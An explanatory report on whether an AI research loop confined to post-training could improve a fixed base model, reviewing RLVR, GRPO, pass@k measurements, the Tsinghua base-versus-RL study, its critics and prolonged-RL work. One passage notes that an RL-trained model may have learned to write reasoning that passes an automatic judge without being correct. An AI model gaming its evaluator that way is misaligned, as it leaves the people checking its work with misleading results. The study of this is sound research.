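# Limits of an automated AI improvement loop confined to post-training

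## The question and the terms it needs

In a hypothetical automated AI improvement loop confined to post-training, AI agents take over part of the research that makes language models more capable. They work only on the later stages of training and don't change the model produced by the first and longest stage. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe AI companies that already use AI systems to write code, analyse papers and generate training data for their own research. If agents did all the later-stage work, each improved model could carry out the next round of research. The loop might then speed up, or it might reach a limit that further research on the same starting model cannot overcome.

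The answer matters for the argument about a software intelligence explosion, a period of accelerating AI progress driven only by AI-made software improvements while the stock of hardware stays constant. Such an explosion requires returns to research, written r, above 1, where r is the number of times AI software doubles in capability for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Eth and Davidson use "software" broadly, to include model architectures, training algorithms, data, fine-tuning and the tools around a model. They consider that the months it takes to train a new model might slow an explosion, and they suggest that shorter fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools might keep progress going despite the delay. A loop confined to post-training relies heavily on the fine-tuning part of that suggestion.

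### From pretraining to changed weights

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, developers run trillions of tokens of text through the model and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush and then went on to executive orders, a plant-variety treaty and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

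Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, and it changes much more than the model's conversational style. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for one model family. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and "midtraining" used a further 100 billion. A third stage taught the model to handle long documents, and post-training came last. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the first three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, and post-training took about nine.

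A small counting problem can illustrate the stages of post-training. How many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5? There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. A base model given this question may solve it, or it may write another question, as if continuing a worksheet.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Developers collect questions with worked solutions, written by people or by another model, and train the model to predict the solutions token by token. The updates are computed the same way as in pretraining but on different text, and the model learns to respond to questions with answers. Many recipes add a stage of preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same question to train the model to favour the better one. Lambert regards this stage as largely a matter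 of style.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), by contrast, trains a model without showing it solutions. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tülu 3*. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* In their account, the model writes its own answers, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the expected reward.

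Suppose the model samples eight answers to the counting problem. Two are correct, at 46. The other six are wrong, and most of them give 52 because they count the multiples of 15 twice. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with that average, so each correct answer has an "advantage" of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The usual formula also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the size of these numbers but not their signs. For every token in every answer, the algorithm calculates which small change in the weights would make that token more probable. It moves the weights in that direction if the answer's advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The model then subtracts the overlap a little more often on similar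 problems.

The program that checks the answers reads only the last line, so a sample that reaches 46 through bad reasoning gets the same reward as one that reaches it through sound reasoning. If all eight samples are wrong, the average reward is 0, every advantage is 0 and the weights do not change. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a central weakness of the method. The weights also stay the same when all eight samples are correct, because the rewards are again equal. Under RLVR, the model therefore learns only from problems that it sometimes solves.

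### One round of the loop

In the confined loop, an agent proposes a change to the post-training recipe, such as a new set of problems, a different reward or another learning rate. The agent is a language model that can write and run code and use other tools. It tests the change in a short training run and scores the result on problems kept out of training. If the score improves, the agent runs the full training, and the improved model becomes the agent for the next round. That round can continue training from the latest weights or start again from the base model with the better recipe. Both count as confined because neither repeats pretraining.

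Most of a round has already been run on a small scale. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, a target test, one H100 chip and ten hours. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The agent first measured the base model, which solved none of 20 problems. It searched the web for training data, wrote a filter to keep test problems out, and started training on about 203,000 examples, but this timed out after nearly six hours. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, repaired a missing configuration file and reached 28.7%. A final training run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%, after nine hours and twenty minutes in all. The loop was not closed, because the trained model did not become the next agent, and with four billion parameters it would have been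 a poor agent.

The example shows why post-training is a plausible first target for automation. Runs can be short enough for an agent to fail, change its approach and try again within a day, and Rank and colleagues stress that standard tests give a clear score. Pretraining a frontier model takes too long for this. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, put the training time of a leading model at about three months.

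The advantage of cheap experiments is easy to overstate. Lambert estimates that developing a post-training recipe can cost 10 to 100 times as much as the final runs, and he mentions one reinforcement learning run that continued for another 21 days. Eth and Davidson also observed that fine-tuning was taking longer and becoming more central to what models can do. A loop that depends on cheap experiments slows down if the useful ones become expensive.

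### A strict version and a loose one

Whether the loop has a ceiling depends a good deal on what the agents may train the model on. In the strict version, the model learns only from its own checked outputs, as in RLVR or fine-tuning on those of its answers that pass the check. The problems and the checking program still bring in information from outside, but a right-or-wrong reward conveys at most one bit per sampled answer.

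The loose version allows any data. Agents may download worked solutions, pay for new ones, fine-tune for as long as they like, or use distillation, which means training on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The agents in PostTrainBench worked under loose rules and had web access. Yue and colleagues found that distillation can give a model reasoning patterns it lacked, but they did not find this for RLVR. However, a stronger teacher has usually had better pretraining. A loop that relies on such a teacher benefits from that pretraining, so its gains are weak evidence of what a fixed base model can achieve by itself.

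The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) sorts methods by whether the training text comes from the model itself ("on-policy") or from elsewhere ("off-policy"). This nearly matches the distinction made here, with one exception. In on-policy distillation, the model writes the answers and a teacher model supplies the training signal token by token. That method belongs to the loose version because the knowledge comes from the teacher.

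At its extreme, the loose version amounts to more pretraining. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT models on 100 billion tokens of code to make Codex, an early programming model. They expected that starting from a pretrained model would help. It made learning faster but did not improve the final result, which they thought was possibly because the fine-tuning dataset was so large. When fine-tuning contributes so much that the base model has little effect on the result, a ceiling set by the base model hardly matters.

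Olmo 3 also blurs the line between base-model training and post-training, but from the base-model side. Its midtraining also came to 100 billion tokens, and its developers deliberately mixed in instructions and worked reasoning, yet they count the stage as part of making the base model. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3's post-training. No natural boundary separates those 45 billion tokens from the 100 billion before them. So the claim that post-training alone can improve a model arbitrarily far is close to trivial if "post-training" may include trillions of tokens of new text. The claim has content under a strict definition, and a result obtained under a looser one does not automatically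 apply there.

### Counting attempts

Researchers compare models over many attempts at each problem to tell whether training has added an ability or only made an existing one more reliable. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is single-attempt accuracy.

If a model has a chance p of solving a problem at each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt therefore has a chance of 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%, of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

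In practice nobody knows p. Chen and colleagues therefore sample n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share that contain at least one. Putting the observed rate c/n into the simpler formula looks equivalent but gives a biased estimate. With four samples, one of them correct, and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain the correct answer, so the estimator gives 0.5. The shortcut gives 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44.

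A model's coverage is the set of problems it solves at least once within a stated large number of attempts. Sharpening is training that makes answers the base model could already produce more likely, without adding to coverage. Expansion is training that adds problems outside the base model's coverage. If RLVR lifts the counting problem from 1% to 60%, that is sharpening, because pass@1 rises sixtyfold while pass@256 only goes from 92% to nearly 100%. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions on pass@k when k is large, which is why so much of the debate is about coverage.

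Coverage is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, since, as Yue and colleagues point out, even random tokens would hit on a correct solution given an astronomical number of tries. It also counts lucky guesses in mathematics, where only the final number is checked. And pass@k assumes that something can pick out the correct answer afterwards. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex that solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample and 77.5% when they used the test suite to choose among 100. When they used the model's own confidence to choose, it solved 44.5%. An agent doing research often has no test suite for its ideas, so sharpening alone could make it a much better researcher, even if its coverage never grew.

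### Where a ceiling could lie

The base model might set the limit. On this view, post-training brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, and a strict loop would slow down as the model's single-attempt accuracy approached its coverage. Only new pretraining, or enough outside data to amount to it, would help.

Compute might set the limit instead. Reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to generate answers. The gain from each doubling of compute can shrink until the score flattens near an asymptote, the value that a fitted training curve approaches as compute grows without limit. Fixed hardware also limits how many experiments the agents can run at once, no matter how many they propose.

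The remaining candidate is the training signal. RLVR provides no signal on problems where every sample fails or every sample succeeds, and it needs a program that can check whether an answer is correct. Such programs exist for arithmetic and for code with tests. But no quick check can establish whether a research direction is worth a month of computing, and a self-improving loop would most need to train that kind of judgement.

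The fact that a loop has stalled doesn't show which of these limits it has reached. For example, a base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 2.5% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so a coverage test of that size will usually class the problem as beyond the model. If RLVR samples answers in groups of eight, only about one group in 1,250 will contain a correct answer, so it gets almost no signal from the problem. With 10,000 samples per problem, the model would have a 63% chance of finding at least one correct answer to learn from, but it would have to generate 1,250 times as much text as it does with eight.

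## The Tsinghua study of base and RL-trained models over many attempts

The best-known evidence for a limit set by the base model comes from Yue and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University. They gave base models and their RLVR-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at the same problems. In the final version of the study, from November 2025, they conclude that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. Critics have disputed the study's method of counting correct solutions, and later work traces part of the result to a fault in training.

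### Models, tests and attempts

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models with RL-trained versions that other groups had released. The base models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRLZoo, which applied GRPO directly to base models and rewarded only correct final answers. Two others, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, had strong scores on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition. The other tests ranged from the grade-school word problems of GSM8K to olympiad problems.

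The study also covered programming and questions about diagrams. The starting models for these tasks had already been through instruction tuning or distillation, because RLVR in these areas tends to be unstable when it starts from a raw base model. These comparisons isolate the effect of the RL stage, but they provide less evidence about what a base model can do.

The number of attempts was 128 for GSM8K, MATH500 (500 competition problems) and Minerva (mathematics and science questions with free-form answers), and 1,024 for AIME 2024. Both models in each pair got the same prompt and sampling settings. The prompt contained no worked examples, although researchers commonly give base models a few to show the expected format. Leaving them out probably handicapped the base models, so it cannot explain why they did well.

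### Where the curves cross

A hypothetical example shows how RL training can make a model far better when it gets one attempt per problem but worse when it gets 256. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving any problem on a test at each attempt. After RL training, it has a 90% chance per attempt on 80% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model |
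|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 72% |
| 4 | 4% | 80% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% |
| 64 | 47% | 80% |
| 256 | 92% | 80% |

The trained model is 72 times as likely as the base model to solve a problem in one attempt, but it gains almost nothing after a few attempts. The base model keeps solving new problems and overtakes it at 161 attempts. At 256 attempts, the trained model's coverage is 12 percentage points lower.

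Across the mathematics tests, the trained models led when allowed only a few attempts, and the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024, but the base models still overtook them. Yue and colleagues found similar trends in programming and visual reasoning.

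They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, which let them follow one model as training went on. They trained it on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, using GRPO with eight sampled answers per problem. They tested it on another 821 Omni-MATH problems they had held back, and on MATH500, whose problems come from outside the collection.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
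|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 training steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on the Omni-MATH test had more than doubled, while coverage was only 0.8 points below the base model's, or about seven of the 821 problems. By step 450, the coverage deficit had grown to 5.2 points, or about 43 problems, and pass@1 had risen by only another three points. Between the same two steps, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. Much of the later training therefore improved the model on problems it had already seen.

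Yue and colleagues write that base models consistently surpass trained models as k increases, across all tests and model families, but their figures are more mixed. Of the six RL algorithms they compared on the same data, three (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) matched or slightly exceeded the base model at 256 attempts on the Omni-MATH test, scoring 69.2% to 69.7%. On MATH500, all six finished slightly above it. These differences are too small to show that RLVR expands coverage or that it necessarily shrinks it. It is better supported that RL training improved pass@1 much more than pass@256. On the Omni-MATH test, pass@1 rose by 14 to 18 points, depending on the algorithm, while pass@256 never rose by as much as one point.

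The models are small by current standards, and the study's training runs were short. In a talk at NeurIPS, Yue and colleagues added a preliminary check on Mistral's Magistral Medium, a June 2025 model they considered close to the frontier in reasoning. They saw the same pattern and limited their conclusion to "current RLVR".

### Whether the base model already contains the answers

Average scores don't show whether the two models solve the same problems, so Yue and colleagues also listed the problems each one solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a set of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, which collects recent contest tasks, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

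On Minerva, RL training raised the success rate on many problems from 10% or 20% to nearly 100%, but it also increased the number of problems with a success rate of zero. The higher average came from problems that the base model could already solve some of the time.

Yue and colleagues also tested how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. They sampled 16 answers from each model to each of two AIME 2024 problems, then computed the perplexity of all the answers under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token in a text, so it is lower when the model finds the text more predictable. For example, if a model gives every token in an answer a probability of one half, the answer's perplexity is 2. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range covered by the base model's own answers,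 which suggests that the base model would readily write answers like them.

The perplexity result is weaker evidence than the lists of solved problems, because it covers only two problems and an average over tokens can hide an unlikely but essential step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one unusual idea, and the base model gives the token that introduces it a probability of 1 in 10,000. That token raises the perplexity of the whole answer by less than 1%, yet the base model would take that step only once in 10,000 attempts. Low perplexity therefore shows that the base model gives the trained model's tokens high probability on average, but not that it would find the same solution in a feasible number of attempts.

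Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by its much larger model DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues compared the distilled model with the same base model and with Oat-Zero, an RLVR-trained version of it. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every number of attempts they tested.

If 7-billion-parameter models were too small to solve more of these problems, or if pass@k at large k could not detect an improvement, distillation would have shown no gain either. The models were therefore capable of learning more than RLVR taught them. But the additional ability came from a stronger teacher, so the result supports only the loose version of the loop.

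Yue and colleagues suggest that the cause is how RLVR explores. A program learning Go can start with random legal moves and still finish games, so it gets a signal from the beginning. A language model that started with random tokens would almost never produce a solution. Pretraining solves this problem by making sensible answers likely, but it also keeps most samples close to what the base model would write. Samples that differ more are mostly nonsense, and RLVR makes them even less likely.

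### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses become likely over 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such guesses inflate the base model's score at large k.

One of their examples concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The problem asks for the greatest number that is less than the square of one diagonal for every such rhombus. Qwen2.5-32B wrote that the rhombus must be a square, which is false, and then misplaced the point where the diagonals meet. Its final answer, 480, was still correct.

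Wen and colleagues replace pass@k with CoT-Pass@K. CoT is short for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An attempt counts only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. If a model gives the right answer to a problem in 3 of 256 samples, but only one of the three has sound reasoning, its pass@64 on that problem is 58% and its CoT-Pass@64 is 25%.

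There were too many solutions to check by hand, so the researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each one three times. They reported separate results for accepting a solution with at least one approval, a majority, or all three. They also inspected by hand some of the problems where the two measures disagreed.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as in the Tsinghua study. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The lead was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised their solutions.

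The other mathematics tests gave the critics less support. On MATH500 and AMC23, another set of American competition problems, the base model could reach sound solutions with enough attempts, and training made little difference at large k. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between DAPO's training data, which consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and Minerva, which contains many physics questions. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that what the model learned in training did not carry over to physics.

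The Tsinghua group checked for lucky guesses by reading the models' correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems they could solve, those with success rates above zero but below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, the group first removed problems that the model could occasionally guess without reasoning. Among the remaining hard problems that the group could judge, the base model had a sound solution for five of six, and the trained model did for four of six.

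These hand counts involve few problems. The AIME counts also come from a model with 7 billion parameters, while Wen and colleagues tested one with 32 billion, so the two groups' findings on AIME 2024 do not directly contradict each other. Wen and colleagues' study is larger but depends on an automatic judge. They acknowledge that DAPO may have learned to write reasoning that passes this particular judge without necessarily being correct.

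Their programming results don't depend on the judge, because a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which Nvidia trained with RLVR, beat its starting model at up to 1,024 attempts on most versions of LiveCodeBench. Skywork-OR1-7B, which another group trained from the same starting model, did too, and its whole advantage at large k came from medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had found no such gain for DeepCoder-14B. All three models started from distilled models, so the difference probably comes from the training recipes or data. In mathematics, Skywork's RLVR-trained model had no clear lead at large k, even under the stricter count.

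Wen and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. They assume that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share p of samples has sound reasoning, the average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. Before GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, the expected advantage is (1 − p)(α − β) for a sample with sound reasoning and −p(α − β) for one without it.

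With p = 20%, α = 90% and β = 10%, these come to +0.64 and −0.16. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though the checking program never reads it. But it doesn't remove all flawed reasoning. After 400 steps of a DAPO run that Wen and colleagues reproduced, the model answered most of its training problems correctly almost every time, although for the median problem the judge still found errors in the reasoning behind about 30% of the correct answers. Since nearly every sample received the full reward, training had little signal left to remove these errors.

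The argument also requires the model to produce some sound reasoning already. If p is zero, no sample receives the positive advantage, so training has no sound reasoning to make more likely. The theorem therefore explains sharpening, in which existing sound reasoning becomes more likely, but gives no reason to expect expansion.

The stricter count is a partial rebuttal of the Tsinghua study. It shows that large-k scores overstate what base models can do on tests with easily guessed answers, and the programming results show that some RLVR recipes can add coverage at 1,024 attempts. The study's result still holds on MATH500, AMC23 and Minerva. Even the RLVR model's lead on AIME could come from sharpening if the base model reaches a sound solution once in several thousand attempts.

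### Why trained models lose problems

After training, Qwen2.5-7B no longer solved four AIME problems that its base model had solved. This would not happen if training only made good answers more likely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, July 2026) calls this pattern "pass@k inversion", in which accuracy at one attempt rises while the number of problems solved over many attempts falls. The paper sorts problems into four classes by the base model's chance of success on each attempt.

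| Class | Base model's chance per attempt | Expected effect of RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Solved easily | above 60% | more reliable |
| Reachable | 10% to 60% | more reliable |
| Boundary | about 0.2% to 10% | the model may lose the problem |
| Out of reach | below about 0.2% | little to lose |

Zhou sets the lower limit at a 40% chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts, or about 0.2% per attempt. A problem counts as out of reach if the base model's chance is at or below that limit.

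The losses should occur in the boundary class. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight samples has a 92% chance of containing no correct answer, in which case the problem gives GRPO no training signal. Other problems in the batch still update the same weights. Those updates make the model's outputs more uniform overall, which can make the rare correct approach even rarer before it is ever sampled. The model then loses the correct answer because it goes too long without being rewarded for it, even though no training step rewards a wrong answer.

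An idealised version of the training would not cause this loss. If the algorithm could average over every possible answer, it would raise the probability of correct answers whenever that probability was above zero. The loss comes from using only a handful of samples, so Zhou treats it as a fault of the training procedure.

The results in the Tsinghua study fit this account. Raising the number of samples per problem from eight to 32 lowers the chance of missing a solution that the model produces 1% of the time from 92% to 72%. Yue and colleagues found that training with 32 samples gave better coverage at 128 attempts than training with eight, although they ran the 32-sample version for only 220 steps. They also raised the randomness of the trained model's sampling until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. This recovered only part of the lost coverage, as one would expect if training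 had reduced the probability of some correct approaches to nearly zero.

Longer training can also reduce coverage. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a run in which pass@1, averaged over Minerva and OlympiadBench, rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth pass would have avoided this loss of coverage and given up almost no accuracy.

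Zhou proposes checking the base model first. If at least one of eight base-model samples solves a problem, training proceeds as usual; otherwise, a penalty keeps the model close to the base model's behaviour on that problem. Zhou reports that this raised pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test to 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the base model, and that pass@1 improved too. The method produced practically no gain on out-of-reach problems.

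These figures need independent confirmation. Zhou is the sole author, the paper went to a workshop, and the experiments cover one model family. The scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal at 1 and 256 attempts on both tests, although the paper describes a separate run with a different batch size and far more steps. Two independent runs would almost never agree so exactly. Zhou also counts 654 lost problems in the boundary class but only 201 in all classes together, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The argument about small samples doesn't depend on these numbers, because it follows from how GRPO works.

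The invented example from earlier can show the difference between losing coverage and failing to expand it. Suppose training again lifts 80% of the problems to a 90% success rate but leaves the other 20% at 1% instead of making them unsolvable. Pass@1 is still 72%, and pass@256 is now 98.5%, higher than the base model's 92%. The curves no longer cross, but the trained model still solves no problem that was impossible for the base model. A crossing is therefore a sign that training has lost coverage. Restoring that coverage removes the crossing, but a trained model that stays slightly ahead at 256 attempts has not necessarily learned anything new.

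Agents in an automated loop could reduce the loss by stopping training earlier, drawing more samples for hard problems, or using a copy of the base model when the trained one fails. These measures would not help with the harder case, problems that the base model cannot solve at all.

### What sharpening would mean for the loop

If RLVR only sharpens abilities the base model already has, a strict loop can gain no more than the difference between the model's single-attempt accuracy and the base model's score over many attempts. Yue and colleagues call this the sampling efficiency gap, and on the Omni-MATH test it was above 40 points for all six algorithms. Existing methods had achieved less than a third of the available improvement, so agents that invented better methods could still gain a good deal.

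The gains would still shrink towards zero, at least when measured by accuracy on a fixed test. Suppose each round of research closes half of the remaining gap to 69.1%, starting from the 28.3% that Qwen2.5-7B reached after 450 steps. The first three rounds add about 20, 10 and 5 points, which brings the model to 64%. All later rounds together can add only about five more. More capable agents might close the gap in fewer rounds, but the limit would still be 69.1%.

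That level depends on how many attempts the model gets. Nvidia's researchers had reported that AceReason-Nemotron solved four AIME 2024 problems that its starting model missed in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues gave the starting model more attempts and report on their project page that it solved three of the problems within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120.

The Tsinghua researchers suggest that RL might find a solution that has a 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 chance of being sampled if it could draw millions of samples, but would be very unlikely to find one with a 1 in 10 billion chance. They do not claim that RL can never take a model beyond its base. On this view, the ceiling is the point where further progress takes too much compute, and a loop with more compute could raise it somewhat. Two other projects test more directly whether training can pass the ceiling: ProRL, which uses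 a much longer training run, and MATH-Beyond, a test built from problems that base models fail.

A serious argument that sharpening can still lead to progress is that research consists of long chains of steps, and small gains in reliability multiply along a chain. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task in 0.95^50, or about 8%, of cases. A four-point gain on a test of single steps, to 99%, raises the completion rate to 61%, which is nearly eight times as high. At 99.9% per step, the agent completes the task in 95% of cases.

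The length of task that an agent can handle grows even more. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps has an even chance of completing a task of about 13 steps. At 99% the figure is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is nearly 700. An agent's abilities can therefore grow greatly even as its score approaches 100%, and a loop whose test scores had almost stopped rising might still be producing much better researchers.

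How much of this growth requires training depends on what the agent can check. If a program can verify every step, an agent that is 95% reliable per step can try again after a failure. Two attempts per step raise its reliability to 99.75% and its success rate on the whole task to 88%, without any training. If only the finished task can be checked, the 95% agent needs 13 runs on average to get one success and the 99% agent needs fewer than two, so sharpening saves roughly seven-eighths of the compute. Sharpening helps most when the agent can't check its work, because success then depends on a single attempt. But RLVR needs a checking program during training, so this benefit depends on whether reliability learned on checkable problems carries over to work that no program can check. DAPO's lack of improvement on Minerva is weak evidence that it may not.

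The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that the agent cannot notice and repair them. An agent that corrects its own mistakes would do better than these figures, while one that makes the same mistake every time it reaches a certain kind of step would gain less from trying again. Yue and colleagues tested single problems, so their results don't establish how much RLVR raises reliability on 50-step tasks.

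A more basic limit comes from steps the model can never get right. Suppose 1% of research steps are of this kind, scattered at random, and the agent performs all the others perfectly. A 50-step task then has a 61% chance of containing none of them, and sharpening cannot raise the success rate above that. For a 500-step task, the limit is below 1%. As better reliability lets a loop take on longer tasks, the few abilities the base model lacks become the main reason for failure.

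## Long and staged training on problems the base model never solves

A strict loop would most need to learn from problems outside the base model's coverage, but RLVR gets no direct signal from a problem while every sampled answer is wrong. Researchers have tried to get around this by training for much longer, starting with easier problems, and adding a little outside help. Some of the resulting models solve problems that their starting models failed to solve in thousands of attempts. It is harder to tell whether the training added a skill or made a very rare correct answer common.

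### Why a failed group teaches nothing

GRPO scores each answer against the other answers to the same problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the usual formula for the advantage of answer i:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r_i is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If m of the G answers are correct, and ε is small enough to ignore, a correct answer has an advantage of √((G − m)/m) and a wrong one has −√(m/(G − m)). A group of eight gives these values:

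| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes because a lone correct answer in a group gets the largest positive advantage. If no answer in the group is correct, the update doesn't even make the wrong answers less likely.

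The signal therefore depends on how often a group contains both right and wrong answers. Cai and colleagues give the probability of such a mix as 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt and G is the number of attempts in the group. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight has a 0.8% chance of including a correct answer, and a group of 512 has a 40% chance.

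Only the part of the update that comes from that problem's reward is zero. Updates from other problems can make a rare solution even rarer, as in Zhou's account of lost coverage. They can also help, if practice on solvable problems makes an unsolved one solvable. Without outside help, RLVR can expand coverage only through this indirect gain or by happening to sample a correct solution.

### ProRL's long training run

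Nvidia's ProRL (2025), short for "prolonged reinforcement learning", is the best-known attempt to produce such gains. ProRL argues that RL can find solutions absent from the starting model if it runs for long enough and on unfamiliar kinds of task. It reports many tasks that the trained model always solved but the starting model never did, however often it was sampled. The training tasks included puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a set of programs that generate problems about logic, geometry, graphs and games and check the answers.

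Long RL runs tend to stall because the model's answers grow more alike, which leaves GRPO little to compare. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, list the safeguards ProRL added. GRPO normally caps how much one update can change a token's probability. "Decoupled clipping" sets separate caps for increases and decreases, so the probability of unlikely tokens can rise more in each update. "Dynamic sampling" replaces problems on which all answers succeed or all fail. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, and periodic resets replace that copy with a recent version so the penalty doesn't hold the model near its starting point for the whole run.

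Dynamic sampling saves computation but does not extract a signal from an unsolved problem. If ProRL eventually solved such a problem, it either learned from other problems or sampled a rare success.

The choice of starting model weakens ProRL as evidence for a strict loop. ProRL began with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning written by its much larger R1. R1 may have supplied patterns that RL later strengthened. ProRL can still show that RL takes a model beyond its starting point, because the RL stage rewarded the model's own answers, but not that the original Qwen base model would have reached the same level through RL alone.

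Cheng, Huang and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) avoided this difficulty in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by training Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and then testing it on BoxNet, a planning puzzle from Reasoning Gym. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and coverage at 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. The model had received no reward for BoxNet puzzles, so the gain must have carried over from mathematics. On the mathematics tests, coverage at 1,024 attempts mostly fell. Cheng and colleagues conclude that large gains in coverage tend to appear where the starting model rarely succeeds.

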